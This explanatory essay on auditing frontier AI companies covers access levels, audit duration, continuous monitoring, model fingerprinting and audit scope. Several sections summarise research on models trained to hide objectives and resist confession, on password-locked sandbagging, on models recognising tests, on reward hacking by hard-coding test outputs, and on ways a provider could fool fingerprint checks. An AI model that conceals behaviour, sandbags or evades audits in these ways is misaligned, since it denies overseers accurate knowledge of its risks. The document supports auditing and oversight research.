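The model access at AL1, AL2 and AL3 roughly matches that at AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3, apart from the logits, but the two sets of levels differ in duration and in the company information they include. AL3 requires only a little more than 20 business days, so an evaluator could have AL3 access for five weeks and still fall far short of the months that AAL-2 takes. AL1 requires at least 20 business days, so the three-week audit that Brundage and colleagues use as their example of AAL-1 would be too short for AL1.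 None of the three access levels includes staff interviews, board minutes or records of computing power, so an evaluator with AL3 access might learn a great deal about a model without finding out whether the company followed its own release check.

Charnock and colleagues' labels are also rather loose. The information provided at AL1 is labelled "minimal", but it includes the design of the safety filters, which their own taxonomy classes as "substantial". AL2 is labelled "substantial" but offers no more information about training data than AL1, because no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues say that a company need not grant the same level in every respect, and suggest using the taxonomy as a menu.

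### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers have tested audits by hiding a known flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In one experiment (Marks et al., 2025), four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much any kind of access helps.

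*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method that requires training access and tests it on a model of the same kind. The researchers trained an add-on that acts as an honest reviewer and can draw on the model's internal states, but is inactive during the model's ordinary work. The reviewer detected the misbehavior and identified the specific bias the model was exploiting. Without the add-on, the model detected none of its own misbehavior when asked to review itself. Because the biases were fictional, the reviewer's information about them could only have come from the model. The result is striking, but it comes from the method's inventors.

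Sheshadri and colleagues made a much broader comparison, and its results are less favorable to deep access. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

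The auditor was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points compared with using no tool.

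One of the planted behaviors was skepticism toward laws regulating AI. On one version of that model, the auditor found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into recognizable concepts. The concepts it displayed included AI regulation, so the auditor knew what to ask about. But two of the black-box tools did better, each finding the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

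The experiment doesn't justify refusing auditors deeper access, because an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box tool. It is better evidence about which tools to try first. The best black-box tools also needed control over the input format, which a normal chat window doesn't provide and a company may not allow in its public product. The researchers had planted all the behaviors with brief, narrow training, which may make them easier to find than a flaw that emerged gradually. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that an auditor with the weights will find more than one without them.

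### Models that recognize a test

Output-only evidence is even weaker if a model can tell when it is being tested. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, summarize earlier research in which leading models noticed that they were being tested, behaved differently in tests, or lowered their scores to match a weaker system. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluator Apollo Research worried that awareness of the tests might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom deceived anyone in them.

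Let s be the chance that a dangerous model recognizes the auditor's tests and behaves well in all of them. The chance d that the audit finds the danger then can't exceed 1 − s, however many such tests the auditor runs. Suppose the reader sees a 20% chance of a serious hidden problem and s is 50%. Even if the tests catch every dangerous model that doesn't hide the problem, a clean report lowers the 20% only to about 11%. If s were zero, the same report would lower it to zero. To lower it further when s is 50%, the auditor needs evidence that the model can't adjust.

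A model can also underperform, or sandbag, without planning to. Taylor and colleagues mention that this can result from clumsy attempts to erase dangerous knowledge, or from training a model not to refuse openly, after which it may give poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail the tests.

To see whether auditors could detect sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

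In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, two fewer than if they had labeled all five honest. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models.

Black-box methods failed here because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. *Probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, did better and pointed to one of the sandbaggers. But they also raised false alarms over the distracting habits, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust the probes.

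In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but their score rose only to two out of five. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored every sandbagger's full performance on that test. However, it sometimes improved the other models too, so it didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging.

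An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks needs to measure its true ability, but may not need to explain its earlier low score. Fine-tuning the model before testing it therefore seems like a sensible precaution, but AAL-1 auditors don't typically get fine-tuning access. Training on examples from other tests, which the models were not failing on purpose, also didn't work, so the auditor needs a correct example of the task being tested, which may not exist for a truly novel cyberattack.

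The contest was small, and its results could mislead in either direction. The researchers had trained the models directly to underperform, so the auditors had no written reasoning to check for signs of a plan. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that decides to sandbag by reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditor's methods. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

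### Time and skill

In the *AuditBench* experiment, the auditor often had useful evidence and didn't use it well. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing raw text, the auditor never tried it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The auditor had summaries describing this behavior but mistook it for flattery.

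A skilled person might have done better than a small AI model in those cases, but people need time to use the access they are given. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only existing tests, with no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Giving these evaluators thousands of pages of internal documents would add little. Some kinds of access save time. For example, an auditor who can see output probabilities needs fewer samples for an equally precise estimate.

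Auditors may also need the company's help. Brundage and colleagues want companies to give auditors technical support and enough computing power, including for repeat tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often spend weeks or months finding the right code and settings for fine-tuning a model. An auditor who gets the weights without that code could spend much of a short audit working out how to fine-tune the model.

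## Duration and continuous monitoring

The "duration" of an audit can mean how long the auditor works, what period the conclusion covers, or how long the conclusion stays valid afterwards. An auditor might spend three weeks reading a year of filter logs and reach a conclusion about the whole year. Another might spend a year testing one frozen copy of a model, and the work would lose most of its value as soon as the company replaced that model. The durations that Brundage and colleagues give for the AALs, from a few weeks to several years, refer only to how long the auditor works.

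### The period a report covers

Accountants state explicitly what period their reports cover. Companies that host data or software for others often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6 to 12 months according to the publisher Wolters Kluwer (2022). According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table based on the criteria of the American accountants' body AICPA, a Type 2 report must contain management's assertion that the controls "operated effectively throughout the specified period", the auditor's opinion on that assertion, and a list of the tests behind that opinion.

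For an AI company, a Type 1 conclusion might be that a well-designed safety filter was running on 1 June, though the company could have switched it on the day before. A Type 2 conclusion would be that the filter worked from January to June. The auditor doesn't need to be there for six months to reach this conclusion, but does need six months of records and a reason to trust them. The AICPA (2018) guide to SOC 2 work deals separately with changes during the period and changes between periods. Changes between periods matter because they could otherwise be left out of both reports.

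PCAOB's *Service Organizations*, an interpretation that newer rules have since replaced, includes a sample report that the auditor signs on 10 July. The auditor describes the controls as they stood on 30 June and reports tests that cover 1 January to 30 June. The auditor also warns that projecting the conclusions into the future is "subject to the risk that changes may alter the validity of such conclusions", so the report strictly gives no assurance about any date after 30 June. The interpretation did not require auditors to report a design flaw that could cause trouble only in later periods, such as a missing disaster recovery plan. By analogy, an AI auditor could give a clean report on a filter that staff planned to remove the following month.

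Readers rely on such reports well after the period they cover. The British cloud company ANS (2025) published a Type 2 report in October 2025 that covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025, so even its first readers relied on evidence that ended two months earlier. This gap is probably tolerable for a cloud host, but it is less tolerable for a frontier AI company, where Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

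### What more time buys

More time helps first of all with *elicitation*, which means drawing out what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that evaluators with three weeks or less can mostly just run existing tests. With three months, an auditor can notice that the model keeps failing a hacking problem at the same step, build a tool that helps it past that step, and find out whether it can do the rest.

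A longer audit also gives the auditor time to follow up on what it finds. Suppose the auditor discovers in the second week that the company ran its cyber tests with an unusually short time limit. Someone then has to find the engineer who chose the limit, get the original logs and rerun the tests with a longer limit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit as it proceeds, because some important problems appear only once the work has begun. In a three-week audit, the auditor would have little time to use this freedom.

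An auditor who repeats a test months later can see whether the system has changed, which a one-week audit can't show. A longer stay also makes the auditor more likely to see the company make a real decision. If a company makes one major release every 13 weeks, a three-week visit at a random time has about a 23% chance of including one. An auditor who stays for a year will see about four, perhaps including one where a competitor has just released a better model and the safety team wants to delay by two weeks.

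These benefits shrink if the auditor repeats the same method for longer. In a long audit, the earliest findings may also be out of date by the time the auditor writes the report.

### How a conclusion goes out of date

A company can change how its AI system behaves without modifying the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for such changes when they leave an audit result outdated or incomplete. In the earlier example, suppose an auditor has confirmed the company's claim that its model gives no reliable help with novel cyberattacks.

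The company might then edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and remove a sentence about refusing security work. It might loosen a filter because customers complained about false alarms. It might give the model a tool for running code, so that a model that could only suggest an attack can try it, read the error message and try again. It might change the *routing*, the rules for choosing which of several models answers a request, so that hard questions go to a stronger model that the auditor never tested. It might also train the model further, which changes its weights. Each of these changes may be harmless, and the staff who make them may not be thinking about the audit.

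Suppose a *material change*, one large enough to undermine the audit's conclusion, has a 10% chance of occurring in any given week. The chance that none has occurred after 12 weeks is 0.9¹², or about 28%. After a year it is 0.9⁵², or less than half a percent. The 10% figure is invented, and real changes tend to cluster around releases. But even at 2% a week, the chance of a year without a material change is only about 35%, so an annual certificate would probably be out of date before it expired.

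In the example at the start, a clean report lowered the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 2.4% after the year-long audit, and to about 15% after the three-week test. If 12 weeks then pass without monitoring, and a material change would return the reader's estimate to 20%, the estimate after the year-long audit becomes 0.28 × 2.4% + 0.72 × 20%, or about 15%. The year-long audit then gives the reader no more confidence than a three-week test that ended today. Assuming a full return to 20% is too pessimistic, because much of what an auditor learns about staff and procedures still holds after the model changes. But it may be roughly right for claims about one system's behavior.

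### Reviews, monitoring and live certificates

Brundage and colleagues propose to check each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| What changes | How the auditor keeps up |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release procedures, security posture | A deep review every six or twelve months |
| Training runs, further training, releases, incidents | A review whenever one occurs |
| API behavior, configuration, patterns of use | Automated monitoring all the time |

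When issuing a certificate, the auditor records the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the route by which customers reach the model, and the criteria for a material change. Automated monitoring then logs changes and raises an alert when the system departs from the certified settings. The company is supposed to warn the auditor about planned changes in advance. If a material change occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. The lead auditor has to combine the evidence from all these reviews, and a public website could show each company's current status. A simpler alternative is to give the certificate an expiry date.

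Organizations in other industries that hold an information security certificate have to maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. At AI companies, by contrast, outside assessments were still one-off and covered a single point in time when Brundage and colleagues surveyed them in December 2025, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to assess the new risks.

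Suppose that monitoring catches nine out of ten material changes and the auditor suspends the certificate each time. With a 10% chance of a material change per week, about 32% of certificates would still be in force after 12 weeks, and about 88% of those would rest on conditions that had not changed. Without monitoring, all certificates would still be in force, but conditions would be unchanged for only about 28% of them.

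On the same figures, suspending certificates after every material change would leave two thirds of them suspended within three months unless auditors renewed them. The average gap between material changes would be ten weeks, so if a review took longer than that, a company that kept improving its product would hardly ever hold a valid certificate. Tightening a filter after an attack also changes a company's safety settings just as much as loosening one to please customers. If both changes suspend the certificate, staff may put off the repair until the next scheduled review. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reacting, but a rule that let urgent safety fixes go ahead under the old certificate, with a quick review afterwards, would probably work better.

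Reviews after releases and incidents also depend on the auditor finding out that something has happened. Customers will notice a public release, but only staff may know about a new training run or a stronger model that a few engineers have begun to use.

### Why nobody has agreed on a threshold

All of this depends on what counts as a material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on this. Financial auditors have an easier task because they can express most errors in money and compare them with a company's profit or assets. AI auditors have no common unit for comparing a new system prompt, a new tool and a 4-point rise in a hacking score.

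The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. A company might completely retrain a model without changing its dangerous abilities, or change one line in the routing rules and expose customers to a model with no filter. The effect depends partly on the rest of the system. Giving a model internet access matters much more if it can already write working exploits.

A numerical threshold can also miss gradual change and raise false alarms. Suppose that an increase of five percentage points in a hacking score triggers a new review. A company that releases ten updates, each raising the score by two points, will never trigger one if it compares each update with the last, although the total increase is 20 points. The auditor can prevent this by comparing every update with the certified version. But if the model solves about 40% of problems, two tests of 100 fresh problems each will often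 differ by five points or more even when the model hasn't changed. The auditor must then run much bigger tests or accept many false alarms.

Companies also prefer a high threshold for review, since each review costs money and delays a product, while auditors who charge per review gain from a low one. (European regulators face a related question when they decide whether a new model is similar enough to one that a company has already shown to be safe.) The parties will probably agree on a threshold separately for each kind of risk, and only after auditors have seen which changes matter.

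### Checking which model customers get

A certificate is useful to customers only if they are using the model that was audited. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors check this with a statistical signature, or *fingerprint*. Most research on such tests is instead about resellers who charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), for example, audits "shadow APIs", services that claim to provide indirect access to well-known models.

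The tests work because language models have habits. Asked many times to name a color, one model may answer "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while another splits 40 to 60. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) turns this into a procedure that uses answers of a single *token*, a word or piece of a word:

1. The auditor puts a set of questions, many times each, to a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, and records how often each answer appears.
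2. The auditor puts a random selection of the same questions, or paraphrases of them, to the live service.
3. For each question, the auditor computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies. On the usual scale, this is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the two models above it is about 0.07.
4. The auditor averages the results into a score *s*, and accepts that the service runs the claimed model if *s* is no greater than a threshold τ.

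Setting τ too low will reject honest companies, and setting it too high will accept impostors. To measure these errors, the paper compares two halves of one model's answers, which should match, and then halves from different models, which should not. This also shows how many questions an auditor has to ask for a given error rate. The number varies a lot between methods. In a comparison in *KBF* (2026), LLMmap used 8 queries, while a statistical test for whether two models are the same used 250 longer responses from each model.

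Fingerprints are best suited to detecting when a provider has swapped in an unrelated model, and subtler substitutions are harder to catch. A provider can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprinting methods missed this. The paper's test takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from the genuine model. If the service is running the genuine model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The researchers tried the test on quantized, jailbroken, fine-tuned and completely replaced models. The test uses ordinary prompts and sends each only once, so a dishonest provider will find it hard to recognize them and answer them with the genuine model.

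A provider can also substitute a different model for only some requests. If it does so for 5% of them at random, a short test of 8 queries has about a 66% chance of reaching only the genuine model. A test with 250 responses will almost certainly include some from the substitute, but only about a dozen, which may be too few to change the overall pattern.

False alarms are a bigger problem for continuous monitoring than for a single audit. *KBF* sets the 250-response test to a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest service, a normal scientific standard. An auditor who ran such a test every week for a year would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 1% error rate, the chance would still be 41%. A sensible auditor would respond to an alarm by testing again and asking the company what had changed, and would not suspend the certificate because of one result.

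*CertClaim* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness. Existing tests usually compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration. If an honest provider changes its system prompt or its sampling settings (which control how random the answers are), the model may look like a different one. A modified version of the claimed model, however, may still resemble the original more closely than it resembles any other model, and so pass. A leading AI company is unlikely to replace its flagship with a competitor's cheap model, and much more likely to deploy a version of its own model with some extra training. An audit that relies on fingerprinting may miss that version and also flag a harmless new prompt as a change of model.

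*Active* fingerprints might help. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes these marks, which a model's owner implants in advance, from *passive* fingerprints, which rely on the model's natural behavior. An active fingerprint could be a special response to a secret phrase. Implanting one requires the owner's cooperation, which an official auditor normally has. If a company deployed the wrong version by mistake, checking for the mark would expose the error. But a company that wanted to deceive the auditor could train the same mark into both versions, so ruling out deception probably requires evidence from the hardware that runs the model. Fingerprints also can't reveal a separate internal model that the auditor can't query.

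### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear regulators concluded that some things are best checked by people who are on site every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing *resident inspectors* at power plants in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Each plant has at least two, and there are about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed known problems. They also listen to employees' safety concerns and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment.

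An auditor who reads an AI company's monitoring alerts from outside gets little of the context available to someone on site. An alert may show that a filter changed at 2 a.m. on Sunday, but someone on site can ask why, and may have heard on Friday that the change was coming. The closest equivalent to this on-site presence in AI is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its staff.

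Inspectors who work beside the same people for years risk coming to see things as the company does. At nuclear plants, they usually live in the same towns as the employees too. NRC therefore discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships, and moves them after at most seven years. They also inspect other sites, partly to keep their objectivity. The limit used to be five years. In a 1997 paper, NRC staff wrote that this limit seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective, but they were already planning to try a seven-year limit because departing inspectors take years of knowledge about the plant with them. The staff wrote that they aimed to balance objectivity and experience, but gave no formula for doing so.

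Bank regulators in the United States have likewise long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, with the same advantages and the same risk. The examiners' ratings of individual banks are confidential, so the regulator learns from their continuous presence but depositors and investors get little direct benefit. An AI auditor who stayed for years would need to publish regularly for outsiders to benefit.

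Seven years would be too long for an auditor to stay at one AI company, given that Anthropic, a leading developer, is less than seven years old. At AAL-3, the changing subcontractors can bring fresh perspectives, but the lead auditor, who is responsible for the conclusion, stays throughout and is the most likely to have befriended the company's staff. If the lead auditor is a firm, it can rotate its people, as NRC does.

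## Scope, from one AI system to the whole company

An auditor with deep access and years to spend could still examine only one product. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) describes the *scope* of an assessment as how broad or specific its questions are. "Does this filter block these 500 prompts?" is a narrow question, and "Does this company prevent misuse of its models?" is a broad one. The filter could block all 500 prompts even if the company doesn't prevent misuse, because the company may have other models that the filter doesn't protect.

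Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when someone draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. They think AI audits are especially prone to them, partly because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest. A public chatbot comes with an API and documentation, whereas an experimental model that one research team uses may have neither.

### Four abstraction errors

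*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Suppose a company offers a public chatbot, a version with looser filters for a government agency, and a coding agent that only its own engineers use to change files on the company's servers. An auditor who tests the chatbot may correctly report that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. But the coding agent could do more damage, and no outsider has tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing internally breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone would probably have missed those agents.

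*Configuration drift* often begins after an audit, when staff edit a prompt or loosen a filter. But an auditor can also test the wrong configuration from the start. For example, the company might provide a staging copy (a private version for trying out changes) with the strictest filter, while the live service uses a looser one for large business customers. The auditor's finding is then true of the staging copy but may not be true of the service those customers use.

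Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional* safety. A model may refuse to plan a break-in to a company's network but answer several innocent-looking questions in separate chats, which a simple program could send and then assemble the answers into a plan. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests will together let through only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but close to 10% if they miss the same requests, as may happen when the company trained both on the same examples. An auditor who tests each filter separately sees the same results in both cases. Testing parts separately can also make a company look worse than it is, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

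A *boundary mismatch* occurs when a company protects its product well but not its secrets. It might check every API customer's identity, limit how many requests each can send, and watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a server that hundreds of employees can read. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

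An AAL-1 auditor can rule out few of these errors. The auditor's conclusions about the company's procedures apply only to how the company treated the one system audited. AAL-2 auditors can rule out several more errors because they examine a wider range of safeguards and check that customers get the same model the auditors tested. AAL-3 audits cover the whole company, so only a narrow range of these errors remains possible.

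### Models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine three areas. *Models and systems* includes the flagship model, small and cheap models, unfinished models, and versions built for one customer, along with the filters and system prompts around each model and security measures such as user logins. *Computing hardware* covers how much computing power the company has, how well it protects the machines, and how it divides them between development and deployment. *Governance* covers who decides to train or release a model, how the company responds to incidents, how clearly it assigns responsibility, and its *safety culture*, which is roughly how staff behave when safety conflicts with speed.

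Evidence from one part of the company can lead the auditor to problems in another. Suppose the hardware records show that a large group of chips spent six weeks on a job labelled only "research". In interviews, the auditor learns that a team was building a coding agent, and that its manager had decided the release policy didn't apply to internal tools. Tests then show what the agent can do. An auditor who only tested the models on the company's list would have missed the agent, and one who only read the release policy might have assumed that it covered internal tools.

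A company that can't account for its computing power may be hiding something, or its managers may not know what their teams are doing. The auditor may not be able to tell which, but either is a bad sign.

There is no standard way to combine the three into a single assessment of the company. Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", which would extend the safety case from one system to the whole developer. Until one exists, a lead auditor who finds that a company makes excellent release decisions but protects its weights poorly has to use judgment to assess the company overall.

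### The four risk categories

An auditor of the whole company also needs to know which harms to look for. Brundage and colleagues list four categories and compare them with what companies and lawmakers already cover.

| Risk category | Example | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Criminals use a model for a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
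| Unintended behavior | An agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A thief copies a model's weights | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

Auditors are supposed to judge a company against its own policies, the regulations that apply to it and the best practice in its industry. For emotional dependence, an auditor in the United States will find little in company policies or regulations and must rely heavily on industry best practice, where there are also few standards.

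*Structural risks*, which arise as AI changes society, are outside the scheme. For example, people may lose the ability to analyze problems themselves, or an economy that runs on AI may suffer more from a power cut. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on harms directly linked to something a company did or failed to do, and no single company causes a general loss of skill. They don't object to audits of structural risks, and suggest that transparency rules for companies could help people understand these risks.

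To check their list, they compared it with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, or did not cause very significant harm. But people report incidents when something visibly goes wrong on a particular day, and a slow loss of skill would not produce such a report. The check is therefore little help in judging whether it was right to leave structural risks out. The boundary between structural risks and emergent social phenomena is also blurry. One user who can't make a decision without a chatbot falls under emergent social phenomena, but ten million such users begin to look like a structural problem.

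### Procedures and results

For any of these risks, an auditor can ask whether the company followed its procedures and what its systems and safeguards actually do.

A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Its staff might run all the required cyber tests on time, record the scores correctly and hold the release meeting. But if the tests were too easy, or the staff didn't know how to draw out the model's real ability, the model may still help customers write working exploits. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would report full compliance.

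A company can also fail to follow its procedures even when its model is harmless. Anthropic disclosed that it completed some evaluations three days late in the first year of its safety policy, as AI Productivity reported. If a model is harmless, testing it late does not change the result, so an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. The lapse matters mainly because it suggests that tests of the next model may also be late. That model may be more harmful, and staff may release it before the results arrive.

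At each AAL, the auditor does some of both kinds of check.

| Level | Did the company follow its procedures? | What do its systems and safeguards do? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read policies and signed statements; ask key staff who reports to whom | Run private tests and limited attacks on one system |
| AAL-2 | Read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records; interview staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests; attack its safeguards at length |
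| AAL-3 | Review major decisions as they happen; assess safety culture across departments | Monitor all models and deployments; study models' internals |
| AAL-4 | Inspect sites and interview staff at short notice, with several independent teams | Verify the hardware; try to fool the monitoring |

Other frameworks draw the line between procedures and results differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) builds on Jakob Mökander's distinction between *process audits*, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and *technology-oriented audits*, which examine what its AI systems can do. Mökander found that researchers in the two fields rarely talked to each other. Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches, interviewing people to assess the process and examining data, models and experimental results to assess the outcomes.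 They reserve "audit" for the technical half and call the combination "assurance", so a frontier AI audit counts as assurance under their definitions.

Their interviews include people ranging from an organization's leaders to the system's users and the communities it affects. However, their two trials each covered a single system. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, and the other was a tool for allocating housing resources at a public agency. An assessor could complete this process thoroughly and still commit portfolio blindness, since studying the housing tool would not reveal a worse tool elsewhere in the agency. The template for the final report, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, covers both processes and outcomes, which is sensible as long as the assessor states a separate conclusion on each.

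ACCA, a professional body for accountants, separates *conformity assessments*, which determine whether a system complies with laws, standards or other requirements, from *performance assessments*, which measure qualities such as accuracy and reliability. The industry's own approach focuses mostly on results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, describes outside assessments as supporting two stages of a company's work, when it examines what a model can do and when it examines whether the safeguards are good enough. An assessor could help with both without learning how the company decided to release the model or whether anyone was overruled.

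Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that calls for an outside auditor to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standard for what the auditor must test. A filter could pass such an assessment because it works as intended, yet still miss an attack that its designers didn't foresee.

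### Reviews of compliance with a company's own policy

A *safety framework* is a company's own policy for keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low, and 12 companies had published one by May 2025. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. They distinguish these *compliance reviews* from *adequacy reviews*, which assess whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risks. They avoid the word "audit" because audits are usually more formal and give more assurance. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission compliance reviews.

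Suppose a framework promises that a model's safety case will stay accurate after release. The reviewer could use four kinds of evidence:

- *Structural* evidence shows how the company means to govern itself. An organization chart might name the person responsible for the safety case.
- *Procedural* evidence shows how the company puts that intention into practice. The reviewer might read the instructions for updating the safety case, and the emails approving past updates.
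- *Operational* evidence shows what people do. The reviewer might follow one update from start to finish.
- *Technical* evidence comes from the models and the infrastructure. The reviewer might compare the safety case with the system's logs and new test results.

Structural evidence is cheap and exposes little confidential information, but it provides only limited assurance that anyone updates the safety case at all. Homewood and colleagues still offer, as a minimal option, a review that relies on structural evidence alone.

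The reviewer also needs something specific to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into *controls*, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. Their five example controls for the safety case include two people who monitor it, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and records any that are missing. The reviewer can easily check whether a control is in place, but the company could have all five while its safety case was wrong, for instance if both monitors had overlooked a new test result.

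In a compliance review, the reviewer also takes the company's promises as given. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially updated version in February 2026. A reviewer therefore has to say which version the company complied with, and a company that breaks its rules can return to compliance by changing them. The reviewer would assess whether the new rules were good enough only in an adequacy review.

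### How many records to check

No auditor can read every record at a large company, so most claims about procedures rest on a sample. Suppose a company requires a safety check before every release decision, and staff skipped it in 1% of cases. Each new model, customer version and major change to a filter counts as one decision. An auditor who reads 60 records at random has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of missing every skipped check. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor must read 299 records, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 5%.

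If each record takes two hours to check, 60 records take three working weeks and 299 take about 15. The larger sample is feasible in an AAL-2 audit that lasts months, but checking it would take up much of that time.

These figures assume a very large number of decisions. If the company made only 400 in the year and skipped the check in four, the auditor would need to read 211 records, more than half, for a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check. At that point the auditor might as well read all the important records.

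With sixty clean records, the auditor can be 95% confident that staff skipped the check in fewer than about 5% of cases. This may be good enough for minor filter changes, but if the company made 1,000 decisions, staff could still have skipped nearly 50 checks, possibly including one for the most capable model.

The calculation also assumes, as AAL-2 auditors do, that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. If all the skipped checks happened in a team whose records were never included, the auditor won't find one at any sample size. If staff backdated half of the missing checks well enough to fool the auditor, only 0.5% of the records look wrong, and the required sample doubles to 598. No sample is large enough if staff backdated all of them, or if the company picks the records and leaves out those that would reveal skipped checks.

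An AAL-2 auditor can be fairly sure that the company followed its release check for one deployment if the auditor has read all the records for that deployment. It is much harder to show that the company always follows the check. An auditor who claims this should state how many release decisions there were, how many records they read, and who chose those records. It would also be better to read the records of every decision about the most capable models and sample only the rest.

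### The case against wide scope

A wide audit takes up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers as well as the auditors. Homewood and colleagues point out that relevant information may be scattered across many teams, which prolongs the work. They add that some costs don't fall when the scope narrows, so even a modest review may be too expensive for a small developer. A wide audit also exposes more secrets. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties.

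Companies can reduce these burdens by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, fixing known problems in an internal review first, and tracking which files each reviewer opens. Brundage and colleagues also accept that a single audit may cover only one area, as long as a company's audits together cover every area. One team could then examine the security of the model weights and another the release decisions, and neither would need access to all of the company's secrets. But someone still has to look for problems that neither audit covers.

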